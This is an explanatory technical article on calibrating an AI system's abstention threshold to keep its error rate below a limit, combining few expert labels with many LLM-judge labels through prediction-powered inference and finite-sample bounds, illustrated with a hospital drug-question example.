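# Calibrating AI risk with few human labels and many model-predicted labels

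## How risk is calibrated, and why true losses are the bottleneck

Risk calibration adjusts a setting of a finished machine-learning system, usually a threshold, to keep the system's error rate below a stated limit without changing the model itself. The developer runs the system on held-out examples, measures how often it is wrong at different settings, and picks one where the measured error rate is far enough below the limit to allow for sampling error. The statistical methods are well developed, but they assume that someone can tell whether the system was wrong on each held-out example. For long answers, computer code or medical text, this usually takes an expert.

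Suppose a hospital uses a large language model (LLM) to answer clinicians' questions about drug interactions. For each answer, the software computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the clinician sees the answer. Otherwise the system abstains and the question goes to a pharmacist. Raising λ means clinicians see fewer answers and fewer mistakes. A pharmacist has to check an answer to find out whether it is wrong.

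### Loss, risk and the guarantee

The loss L is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad one output is. For the hospital, L = 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and L = 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Other tasks need graded losses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses one minus the F1 score as the loss for extracting names from a text, which gives partial credit when a model finds some of the names. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss at threshold λ over future inputs. For the hospital, this is the share of all future questions that the system answers wrongly.

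The hospital then fixes a risk limit α and a failure probability δ, say 0.1 for each. It collects calibration data, n questions that played no part in training and for which a pharmacist has judged the answers. A procedure turns these data into a threshold λ̂, and the procedure controls risk if

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the draw of the calibration data. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own sample and ran the procedure, about a hundred at most should end up with a threshold whose true risk exceeds 10%. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that the chosen setting need not be the best one, and performance need not be uniform across conditions. A system could meet the limit and still get 40% of the questions about some rare drug wrong. The guarantee assumes that calibration questions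 and future questions come independently from the same distribution.

If abstentions count as zero loss, a system that answers one question in twenty, always wrongly, has a risk of only 0.05. Kotte therefore limits the error rate among the answers given. The same statistical tools still apply. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof that, once the number of answered calibration questions is known, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution, as if the answered questions were a fresh sample of that size. However, n shrinks to the number of questions answered at λ, which can be small at a strict threshold.

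### Upper bounds and an ordered search

At each threshold, the hospital needs an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the data that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting λ to the lowest threshold at which the average calibration loss is below α doesn't guarantee that the true risk is below α. When a threshold's true risk is just above α, the average falls below α in roughly half of all samples, and searching over many thresholds creates more chances for this to happen.

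*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) built a calibration procedure on such bounds. In the hospital's case it runs as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration losses, list the candidate thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the first candidate, compute the upper confidence bound from the calibration losses.
3. If the bound is at most α, certify the candidate and move to the next one.
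4. At the first candidate whose bound exceeds α, stop, and deploy the last one certified.

The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe candidate on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. Each test can therefore use the full δ, no matter how many candidates follow.

Testing the candidates in order allows a much less strict error level for each test. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that, without an order, fifty independent tests of unsafe settings at an error level of 0.01 each would produce at least one false pass with probability of about 0.395. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With Kotte's grid of 200 thresholds, each test would have to run at a level of 0.0005 instead of 0.1.

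The original procedure assumed that risk moves in one direction as the threshold changes. *Learn then Test* (2021) dropped that assumption by testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, later proved that the plain scan with upper bounds is also valid for risks that don't move in one direction. The guarantee holds for any scan order chosen without using the calibration losses, but a poor order can make the procedure stop before it reaches useful thresholds.

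### What a small sample can certify

How far the search gets depends on the bound. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1. It adds a fixed margin to the average calibration loss:

upper bound = average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.107, which exceeds a limit of α = 0.1, so no threshold can pass even if the pharmacist finds no errors. This is absurd in the hospital's set-up, because the strictest candidate threshold may keep the system from ever answering. The system then cannot err, but the threshold still fails the test.

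Binary losses allow a much better bound, Clopper–Pearson, because the number of errors in n calibration items has an exact binomial distribution. *SAFER* (2025), which applies the bound to sets of sampled LLM answers, interprets it as the largest risk consistent with the observed error rate. If the risk were any higher, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. With zero errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about 0.023 for n = 100 and δ = 0.1.

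The gap between the two bounds widens as the limit gets stricter. The table gives the number of labels needed to certify one threshold at δ = 0.1 if the expert finds no errors.

| Risk limit α | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 116 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 461 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 11,513 | 230 |

These are best cases, since real systems make errors. With 100 labels and α = 0.1, the Clopper–Pearson test passes a threshold with up to five errors and fails it with six. A threshold whose true risk is 0.05, half the limit, produces five errors or fewer in about 62% of samples, so the hospital would reject a safe threshold more than a third of the time. The probability of certifying a safe threshold is called the power of the test. Doubling the sample to 200 labels raises the power in this example to roughly 92%.

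If the hospital limits the error rate among answered questions only, the strictest thresholds are harder to certify because they leave fewer answers to check. Kotte considers only thresholds with at least 20 answered calibration questions, but even 20 answers with no errors give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.109, which is above a limit of 0.1.

A system that makes too many errors has to abstain on some inputs, no matter which bound is used or how much time experts spend labeling. Suppose that the LLM would be wrong on a share μ of all questions if it answered everything, and that μ exceeds α. If it answers a share p of the questions with an error rate of at most α, its wrong answers make up at most αp of all questions, and the errors it avoids by abstaining make up at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the system has to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs. At α = 0.1,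 this minimum is 15.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model that Kotte tested on a standard name-extraction dataset, which had μ = 0.24, and 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model with μ = 0.42.

### Betting against an unsafe threshold

Clopper–Pearson requires binary losses, and Hoeffding wastes information when losses vary little. A newer family of bounds covers graded losses and adapts to their spread. It rests on an imaginary bet against the claim that the risk at λ exceeds α. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after each calibration item the wealth is multiplied by 1 − b(L − α), where b is the size of the bet. A loss below α increases the wealth and a loss above α reduces it. After n items the wealth is

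E = ∏ (1 − bᵢ(Lᵢ − α)), with the product over i = 1, …, n.

Each bet bᵢ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α), which keeps every factor non-negative. It may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected value of each factor, given the earlier losses, is 1 − bᵢ(R − α), which is at most 1 because R exceeds α. The expected value of the product is therefore also at most 1. A non-negative statistic with this property is called an e-value.

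Markov's inequality turns the e-value into a test. If a non-negative quantity averages at most 1, it can reach 10 at most a tenth of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. Likewise, when the threshold is unsafe, E reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The hospital can therefore certify λ when E is at least 1/δ. This argument holds at the actual sample size, whatever the distribution of the losses. To get an upper confidence bound on the risk, the hospital can repeat the test with other values in place of α and take the largest one that the test does not reject.

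With α = 0.1 and a constant bet of b = 0.5, each harmless item multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.55. Certifying at δ = 0.1 requires a wealth of at least 1/δ = 10. A hundred items with three errors leave about 18.9, which is enough, but four errors leave only 9.9. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound would still certify with five errors, so it is better than this simple bet for binary losses in a sample of fixed size. However, betting also handles graded losses, and labeling can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, because a sequential version of Markov's inequality (Ville's inequality) covers the whole path of the wealth. An expert can therefore label one item at a time and stop once the threshold is reached.

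Experiments broadly favour betting bounds. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* compared several bounds numerically and recommended Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound for all bounded losses. In a single-author preprint, Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and risk limit. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, a variance-sensitive Bernstein bound certified 72, and a betting bound certified 80. At looser limits, Hoeffding's bound certified more than the Bernstein bound.

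Even with a good bet, certifying a threshold can take many labels. Farzaneh and Simeone give the expected number, for small δ, as roughly ln(1/δ) divided by the largest achievable average growth of ln E per item. For binary losses with α = 0.1, a threshold with a true risk of 0.05 allows growth of about 0.0167 per item, which implies about 140 labels at δ = 0.1. At a true risk of 0.08, growth falls to 0.0024 and the number of labels rises to about 970. A hospital would most like to use thresholds close to the risk limit, because they let the system answer more questions, but these thresholds also need by far the most labels to certify.

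### Why a model's labels cannot simply replace human ones

True losses are easy to obtain when an answer key exists. Kotte's losses come from comparing outputs with stored reference answers, which a computer can do thousands of times. Open-ended answers have no such key, so the usual substitute is a proxy labeller, a model whose labels stand in for human ones. This is most often a second LLM acting as a judge. The hospital might have 100 answers that a pharmacist has checked and 10,000 that only the judge has checked. The loss computed from the judge's label is the proxy loss L̃.

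With N = 10,000 proxy losses Hoeffding's margin drops from 0.107 to 0.011, and it is tempting to run the ordered search on them as if they were true. But the average of the proxy losses estimates the expected proxy loss, which can differ from R. For binary losses the difference is easy to write down. If the judge passes a share m of the wrong answers and flags a share f of the items that have no true loss, then

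expected proxy loss = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)f.

Suppose a threshold has a true risk of 0.15, well over the limit of 0.1, and the judge misses half of the wrong answers and flags 1% of the correct ones. The expected proxy loss is then 0.0835. With the margin added, the upper bound is typically about 0.094, which is below the limit. The threshold therefore passes the test in about 98% of samples, although the guarantee allows at most 10%. A larger N makes this worse, because the margin shrinks while the expected proxy loss stays at 0.0835, so a false pass becomes nearly certain. Ordinary quality checks would raise little alarm, since the judge agrees with the pharmacist on almost 92% of items. Pooling the 100 human labels with the 10,000 proxy labels hardly helps, because it raises the expected average only from 0.0835 to 0.0842.

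A miss rate of that kind is a realistic worry, because judges and the models they grade tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by using each model in turn to judge the others and comparing the verdicts with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the graded model chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own provider or family, which is a problem for developers, who are likely to use a larger model to grade a smaller one from the same family. The study used questions with known answers, and judging free text can introduce other errors, but shared mistakes can inflate accuracy estimates there too.

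A judge that is too harsh is less dangerous than one that is too lenient. It pushes the expected proxy loss above R, so the threshold is stricter than necessary and the system abstains too often, but the guarantee still holds. However, one cannot tell from proxy labels alone whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes estimates from raw judge outputs as systematically biased, and Einbinder and colleagues warn that simply adding model-labelled data to the calibration set can invalidate the calibration. The bias may also change with λ, because each threshold lets through a different set of answers. If the mistakes the judge shares with the LLM are the LLM's most confident ones, the miss rate will be highest at the strict thresholds where the search begins.

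Calibration therefore still needs some human labels, or at least some outside knowledge of how often the proxy errs. Four approaches use this information. Prediction-powered inference, which Einbinder and colleagues brought to risk control, corrects the average loss over the large proxy-labelled set using the average gap between true and proxy losses on a random sample that people have labelled. Error-rate modelling, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses human-labelled items to estimate how often the judge correctly identifies right and wrong answers, then uses those figures to estimate the true rate from the judge's verdicts. Active labelling sends people the outputs on which their labels should be most informative, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Calibration on labels of bounded error sets the threshold directly on proxy labels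 and tightens the risk limit enough to allow for the largest error those labels could contain.

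## Correcting proxy losses with a random sample of true losses

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) treats the proxy labeller as a black box. The hospital doesn't have to know how its judge works, how often it errs or in which direction, as long as it has a random sample of answers that both the judge and the pharmacist have labelled.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) proposed the method for researchers who have a few expensive measurements and many model predictions, such as predicted protein structures. Treating the predictions as measurements gives precise answers that may be wrong, and ignoring them gives valid answers that are less precise than they could be. The method uses the predictions to gain some precision while keeping the answers valid, without assuming anything about the model. Its confidence intervals are narrow when the model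 is accurate and wide when it is not, but they are valid in both cases.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions the method makes about the data. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, the proxy must be independent of the labelled sample, and the inputs the proxy needs must be available for every item. Song and colleagues consider the first two largely untestable, so the hospital has to collect its data in a way that ensures they hold. It can meet the first by choosing at random which answers the pharmacist checks.

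### From household surveys to black-box models

The correction is much older than machine learning. Suppose a statistical office has last year's income for every household but can only afford to ask a few households about this year's. It can estimate this year's average by taking last year's average over all households and adding the average change among those it asked. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of a mean is the same. In computer simulation, the same method is called a control variate, after the quantity it adds or subtracts. That quantity has a known average of zero, and its random variation is correlated with the estimate's, so adding or subtracting it cancels some of the noise.

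PPI extended the idea to arbitrary machine-learning models and to targets such as medians and regression coefficients. Risk is a mean, so risk control needs only the oldest part of this theory. In follow-up work, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) gave the predictions an adjustable weight, and *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covered the case where researchers have to train the model on their own labelled data. Einbinder and colleagues applied PPI to risk control by replacing measurements with true losses and predictions with proxy losses, which gives one estimate of the risk for each threshold.

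### The corrected estimate

At a given threshold λ, the estimate is the average proxy loss on the N proxy-only items plus the rectifier, which is the average of true loss minus proxy loss on the n human-labelled items:

R̂ = (1/N) ∑ⱼ L̃ⱼ + (1/n) ∑ᵢ (Lᵢ − L̃ᵢ).

At the unsafe threshold in the earlier example, the true risk is 0.15 and the judge misses half of the wrong answers. The judge flags 8.35% of the 10,000 answers that only it has labelled. If the pharmacist happens to find 12 wrong answers in the sample of 100, and the judge flags six of these and no other answers in the sample, the rectifier is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. The corrected estimate is then 0.0835 + 0.06 = 0.1435.

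The pharmacist's labels alone would have given an estimate of 0.12. The corrected estimate is closer to the truth because the judge flagged only 6% of the labelled sample, compared with 8.35% of the large set. This suggests that the labelled sample happened to have a lower error rate than the large set, so the estimate should go up. The correction can help even though the judge misses half of the errors, as long as the judge flags more answers when there are more errors.

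Writing the estimate as an adjustment to the human labels also makes room for the proxy weight w:

R̂(w) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ Lᵢ + w [(1/N) ∑ⱼ L̃ⱼ − (1/n) ∑ᵢ L̃ᵢ].

With w = 0 the hospital ignores the judge, and with w = 1 it uses the original PPI estimate.

The estimate is unbiased whatever the quality of the proxy. Both sets of items come from the same distribution, so the average proxy loss has the same expected value, E[L̃], in each of them. Therefore

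E[R̂(w)] = E[L] + w (E[L̃] − E[L̃]) = R.

This argument doesn't depend on the judge's error rates. The expected value would still be R if the judge flipped a coin for each answer or reversed every correct verdict. The result holds at any sample size and for any weight the hospital fixes in advance.

It also holds at each threshold separately. The hospital computes a new rectifier for each threshold, so a judge whose bias changes with λ causes no special difficulty. The pharmacist still checks each answer only once, because the verdict and the confidence score together determine the loss at every threshold.

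### How much precision the proxy adds

An unbiased estimate can still be far from R in any one sample, and the safety margin that the hospital has to add depends on the variance of the estimate. The labelled and proxy-only items are independent, so their variances add:

Var(R̂(w)) = Var(L − wL̃)/n + w² Var(L̃)/N.

The second term is small when N is large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first term, which depends on how closely wL̃ follows L from item to item. Multiplying out the first term gives

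Var(R̂(w)) = Var(L)/n − 2w Cov(L, L̃)/n + w² (1/n + 1/N) Var(L̃).

This is a parabola in w. Its lowest point, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic derive as a special case of a more general result, is at

w* = Cov(L, L̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(L̃)].

At this weight the variance is

Var(R̂(w*)) = [Var(L)/n] × [1 − ρ² N/(n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between true and proxy loss. The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same variance without a proxy:

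n_eff = n / [1 − ρ² N/(n + N)], or about n/(1 − ρ²) when N is much larger than n.

For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.40. With 10,000 proxy labels, the pharmacist's 100 labels give the same precision as about 166 pharmacist labels would alone, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.036 to 0.028. An unlimited supply of proxy labels would raise the effective sample size only to 167, because the correlation between judge and pharmacist limits the gain.

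*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the best weight as closely related to the correlation coefficient. When N is large, the best weight is the slope of a regression of true loss on proxy loss, so it depends on scale as well as correlation. If every proxy loss were exactly half of the true loss, ρ would be 1 but the best weight would be about 2. If a judge's verdicts are negatively correlated with the pharmacist's, the best weight is negative. The formulas for a mean allow weights below 0 or above 1, although in practice people often restrict w to the range from 0 to 1.

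The variance equals that of the human labels alone at w = 0 and w = 2w*, so full weight (w = 1) reduces the variance only if w* is above one half. When N is much larger than n, this is the condition Song and colleagues give for PPI to beat human labels alone, Var(L̃) < 2 Cov(L, L̃). If a proxy fails this condition, the original PPI estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone.

Song and colleagues found such a case in real housing-price data. They had 1,000 labelled items and a model trained on 1,000 others. For one regression coefficient, the average width of the 90% confidence interval was 0.250 with labels alone, 0.257 with full weight and 0.236 with a tuned weight. Tuning requires an estimate of w*, and learning the weight from the same data used to certify the threshold complicates the guarantee.

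### Bias and disagreement are different problems

A badly biased proxy can still be almost as useful as true losses. Suppose doctors grade discharge summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's loss is always 0.2 higher than the doctor's. Then L − L̃ is −0.2 for every summary, so Var(L − L̃) is zero and one labelled summary would be enough to find the offset. PPI at full weight removes the offset and gives an estimate as precise as if doctors had graded all N summaries.

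An unbiased proxy can also be useless at full weight. In a simulation for PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues drew true values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and made predictions by adding independent, zero-mean noise. When the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the formulas for very large N give an effective sample size of n at full weight and 2n at a weight of one half. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, full weight reduces the effective sample size to a quarter of n, while the best weight, 0.2, raises it to 1.25n. The simulation, which used 10,000 predictions, showed the same pattern. The estimate with a tuned weight did much better than the full-weight and labels-only estimates at medium noise, and was close to the labels-only estimate at high noise.

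So precision depends on how much the gap between true and proxy loss varies from item to item. The average gap doesn't affect precision by itself.

With binary losses, a proxy can't have the one without the other. The gap L − L̃ is then −1, 0 or 1, so the judge can be too lenient on average only by passing particular wrong answers. Let d be the share of items on which the judge and the pharmacist disagree, and let b be the judge's bias, E[L̃] − R. Then

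Var(L − L̃) = d − b², with d at least as large as |b|.

A judge with a bias of −0.05 must disagree with the pharmacist on at least 5% of the items, so the variance of the gap is at least 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. If the risk is 0.1, the variance of the true loss is 0.09, so full weight multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1.9, even if all of the judge's errors go in the same direction.

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose the risk is 0.1, N is very large, and three judges each disagree with the pharmacist on 5% of all items.

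- A lenient judge misses half of the wrong answers and flags no correct ones. The best weight multiplies the effective sample size by 1.9.
- A balanced judge misses a quarter of the wrong answers and flags an equal number of correct ones. The factor is 2.1.
- A harsh judge misses no wrong answers but flags 5% of all items by mistake. The factor is 2.7.

At full weight, all three judges give a factor of 1.8 or 1.9. The harsh judge does best at its own best weight, about 0.67, because every answer it passes is correct, so all the remaining uncertainty is in the 15% of items it flags. The errors the lenient judge misses are scattered among the 95% of items it passes.

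### A judge that flips labels at random

To see how accurate a judge has to be, suppose the true risk is 0.1 and, independently for each item, the judge reports the true loss with probability γ and the opposite loss otherwise.

At γ = 0.9, the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Each of these flagged groups makes up 9% of all items.

1. The expected proxy loss is 0.18, so Var(L̃) = 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476.
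2. Both losses equal 1 on 9% of the items, so Cov(L, L̃) = 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.072.
3. The best weight for very large N is 0.072/0.1476, or about 0.49.
4. The squared correlation is 0.072²/(0.09 × 0.1476), or about 0.39, and 1/(1 − 0.39) is about 1.64.
5. At full weight, d = 0.1 and b = 0.08, so Var(L − L̃) = 0.1 − 0.0064 = 0.0936. This is more than the 0.09 that the human labels have on their own.

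The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy. The last two columns show the effective sample size as a multiple of n.

| Judge's accuracy γ | ρ² | Best weight | Multiple at best weight | Multiple at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.37 |

A judge that is right 90% of the time is therefore worse than no judge if the hospital gives it full weight. Half of its flags are false alarms, and a judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the pharmacist on 90% of the items. That second judge's proxy loss is always zero, so it adds no information and does no harm. At full weight, a judge that flips labels at random has to be right about 90.4% of the time to do as well as the one that passes everything.

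The hospital wants to certify thresholds with risks below the limit of 0.1, where the same judges help less. When errors are rarer, a fixed rate of false alarms produces more false alarms for each real error. At a true risk of 0.05, the multiples at the best weight fall to about 5.6, 1.3 and 1.04, and the 90% judge at full weight now cuts the effective sample size roughly in half.

Real judges tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answers rather than at random, and they usually miss errors and raise false alarms at different rates. The variance formulas still apply, because they use only the variances and covariance of the two losses. But the hospital can't calculate these from overall accuracy alone, as the example of the three judges with 95% agreement shows. It needs to know both error rates or estimate the covariance directly from its labelled sample.

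### When the same labels train and correct the proxy

An off-the-shelf judge was built without the pharmacist's labels. But the hospital might want to fine-tune the judge on those labels, or try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the pharmacist. It would then be using the same labels to improve the proxy and to measure its errors.

If fine-tuning makes the judge memorise all 100 labels, the proxy loss equals the true loss on every labelled answer, so the rectifier is zero. The corrected estimate is then just the raw proxy average on the other 10,000 answers, and the standard formula gives it almost no uncertainty. The problem is milder with partial memorisation, but the judge's errors are still smaller on the labelled sample than on new answers, so the correction is unreliable and the interval is too narrow.

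Song and colleagues measured the damage from reusing labels on the housing data, using a model that predicts prices. In one test, they trained the model on 1,000 separate items plus the 1,000 labelled items they later used for the correction. The nominal 90% intervals for three of the four regression coefficients contained the true value in only 47% to 54% of the runs. With 23,000 separate training items, reusing 1,000 labels did no visible harm, because they were a small part of the training data. When the model was trained only on separate items, coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. A hospital with 100 labels and no other training data would be in a worse position than Song and colleagues were in the first test.

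The simplest remedy is to train the judge on some of the labels and compute the rectifier from the rest. This is valid, but it uses each label for only one of the two tasks. Cross-fitting uses every label for both, but never corrects a model with labels it was trained on. In the version that Zrnic and Candès call cross-prediction, the hospital would proceed as follows.

1. Divide the 100 labelled answers at random into ten groups of ten.
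2. Fine-tune ten copies of the judge, each on the 90 labels outside one group.
3. Let each copy label the ten answers it did not train on, and average the gaps between true and proxy loss over all 100 answers. This is the rectifier.
4. Let all ten copies label the 10,000 proxy-only answers, and take the average of all their proxy losses.
5. Add the rectifier to this average.

Each copy of the judge was trained on neither its ten held-out answers nor the 10,000 others, so its expected proxy loss is the same on both. The two terms therefore cancel, as they did for a fixed judge, and the estimate is again exactly unbiased.

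The uncertainty of the cross-prediction estimate is harder to work out, because the ten copies of the model share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if training is stable, meaning that the predictions settle down as the training set grows, even if they don't become accurate. They concede that stability is difficult to verify for complex models, but the intervals had satisfactory coverage in their experiments. In one, they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and as few as 319 labels from field visits. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either the labels alone or PPI with a split sample.

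Cross-fitting can't make a weak proxy informative. Song and colleagues trained price models on 1,000 labels with three input variables, and the cross-fitted intervals were about as wide as those from labels alone, or wider. The intervals shrank substantially only after the researchers added an artificial input closely related to price. The original cross-prediction method also gives the proxy full weight, so it can lose precision in the same way as the original PPI.

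### Reweighting the labelled sample

*MEC* (Lee and Kim, 2026) combines cross-fitting with a protection against poor proxies. It adapts calibration weighting, a survey technique unrelated to risk calibration. The technique weights the labelled items as equally as possible while making their weighted average proxy loss match the average proxy loss of the large set. The estimate is the weighted average of the true losses.

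In the hospital's sample, the judge flagged 6 of the 100 labelled answers, compared with 8.35% of the large set. Calibration weighting counts each flagged answer as 1.39 answers and each unflagged answer as 0.975, so flagged answers make up 8.35% of the weighted sample. All 6 flagged answers were wrong, and so were 6 of the 94 unflagged ones. The weighted error rate is (6 × 1.39 + 6 × 0.975)/100, or about 0.142. The PPI formula gives the same result with a proxy weight of 0.94, the regression slope in this sample.

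Lee and Kim explain this by proving that, for one choice of distance between the weights, their estimate equals a regression-based estimate from survey sampling, which in large samples is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight. Shifting or rescaling the proxy losses therefore does not affect precision. A judge whose losses are all half the true size, plus 0.2, is as useful as a perfect one. Precision is reduced only by the part of the proxy's error that no shift or rescaling can remove. For graded losses, this means that errors of scale, like a constant offset, can be corrected without losing precision.

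In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled items, 100 to 500 labelled ones and 2,000 repetitions, the method's 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage and were narrower than those from cross-prediction. With 100 labels, cross-prediction gave wider intervals than the labels alone for two of the four types of model that Lee and Kim tried. But their main comparison is with versions of PPI and cross-prediction that give the proxy full weight, and tuning that weight might have produced much of the same gain. Their proof of approximate normality also assumes that, after the best shift and rescaling, the cross-fitted proxy converges to the true expected outcome for each item. This is a strong assumption for a black-box model, and stronger than what Zrnic and Candès require.

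Other variants deal with practical problems of cross-fitting. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers a less obvious form of label reuse. If a researcher makes held-out predictions for all labelled items but then uses all the labels to fit one final adjustment, each label influences its own adjusted prediction. Fitting both the model and the adjustment without the group being predicted makes the estimate exactly unbiased again. Cross-prediction estimates its variance by retraining the model on many random subsamples (30 in the synthetic experiments of Zrnic and Candès). *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) avoids this retraining by deriving the standard errors of a weighted, cross-fitted estimate directly, and proves that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in the limit of large samples. The intervals may not have that coverage for a hospital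 with 100 labels and only a handful of errors among them.

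## Finite-sample risk control with corrected losses

The PPI estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but to certify a threshold the hospital needs an upper confidence bound that is valid with only 100 labels. Einbinder and colleagues give two such bounds. The first works for any loss between 0 and 1, while the second works only for binary losses but is usually tighter when labels are scarce. The hospital can use either one in the ordered search, in place of a bound computed from true losses alone.

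### One corrected loss for each label

Hoeffding's bound and the betting bounds take a list of independent numbers with a known range and bound their common mean. The PPI estimate isn't the average of such a list, because it adds an average over 10,000 items to an average over 100. Einbinder and colleagues therefore regroup the data. At a given threshold, the hospital does the following:

1. Divide the N proxy-only items into n blocks of equal size, without looking at their losses. With 10,000 items and 100 labels, each block has 100 items. If N is not a multiple of n, drop the few items left over.
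2. Pair each block with one human-labelled item.
3. For each pair, compute a corrected loss:

Wᵢ = (average proxy loss in block i) + Lᵢ − L̃ᵢ.

The average of the n corrected losses equals the PPI estimate at full weight, so regrouping doesn't change the estimate. Each corrected loss Wᵢ is unbiased because the expected proxy losses cancel within each pair. The corrected losses are independent because no item belongs to more than one pair.

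Like the pharmacist's labels alone, the corrected losses give the hospital 100 independent numbers with mean R, but with a different spread. Suppose the judge flags 5 of the 100 answers in a block. If the judge and the pharmacist agree on the paired answer, the corrected loss W is 0.05, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the judge misses an error, W is 1.05, and if it raises a false alarm, W is −0.95. With a good judge, nearly all the corrected losses are close to R.

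### The cost of a wider range

A true loss lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected loss can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, because the block average is between 0 and 1 and the correction is between −1 and 1. Bounds that hold at any sample size have to allow for these extremes, even if they never occur in the data.

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the width of the range, so it triples. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.107 to 0.322. To bring it down to 0.1, the hospital would need 1,037 labels instead of 116, even if the judge is perfect.

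Einbinder and colleagues recommend Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound, which is tighter when the spread is small. The range still matters because it limits the bet. Each item multiplies the wealth by 1 − b(W − α), and this factor must not be negative when W = 2. Farzaneh and Simeone note that the largest allowed bet is therefore 1/(2 − α), or 0.53 at α = 0.1. For true losses it is 1/(1 − α), or 1.11.

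This limit can cancel the benefit of a very good judge. Suppose the judge is perfect and the system makes no errors at some strict threshold. With true losses and the largest allowed bet, each item multiplies the wealth by 1.11, so it reaches 10 after 22 labels. With corrected losses, each item multiplies it by only 1.053, so the hospital needs 45 labels. At a true risk of 0.05, a perfect judge reduces the number of labels from about 140 to about 89, far less than the roughly hundredfold gain the variance formula would suggest.

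Rescaling doesn't avoid the problem. If the hospital converts each W to (W + 1)/3, which lies between 0 and 1, and applies an ordinary betting bound, the risk limit changes with the scale, and the largest allowed bet is the same once converted back. Einbinder and colleagues tried both versions and found little difference in power. Their formula limits the bet further, to one third, which is safe for every candidate value of the risk.

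A narrower range would allow larger bets, but the hospital has to know that range before it sees the data. In a simulation of wireless scheduling, Farzaneh and Simeone made an artificial proxy by shrinking the true loss towards its mean and adding a small offset. This kept every corrected loss between 0 and 1, so they could use the same bets as for true losses. A hospital with a real LLM judge can't assume that its corrected losses will stay in that range.

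### Splitting the failure probability

In the original PPI method, Angelopoulos and colleagues get a different finite-sample bound by computing one confidence set for the expected proxy loss and another for its bias, then adding the two. For risk control, the hospital would bound the expected proxy loss with failure probability δ₁ and the expected value of L − L̃ with failure probability δ₂, where δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. The probability that either bound fails is at most δ, and if both hold, their sum is at least R.

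The block construction needs only one bound, so it can use all of δ, which Einbinder and colleagues suggest may make it more powerful. Splitting δ between two bounds has two drawbacks. The bound on the bias, which rests on the few human labels, must meet a stricter level than δ. Adding the two margins also allows for both estimates being too low at once, which is less likely than either one being too low.

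These disadvantages are substantial in large samples. Suppose there are 100 proxy losses for every label, and the judge flags 5% of all answers, misses errors in another 1%, and raises no false alarms. With δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.09, the normal approximation gives a total margin about 40% wider than that for the corrected losses.

In small samples, however, bounding the means of L − L̃ and the proxy losses separately can give a smaller total margin than bounding the mean of W directly, because L − L̃ has a narrower range than W. With 100 labels, 10,000 proxy losses and the same split, the Hoeffding margins are 0.219 for L − L̃ and 0.015 for the proxy losses. Their sum, 0.235, is below the 0.322 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the corrected losses.

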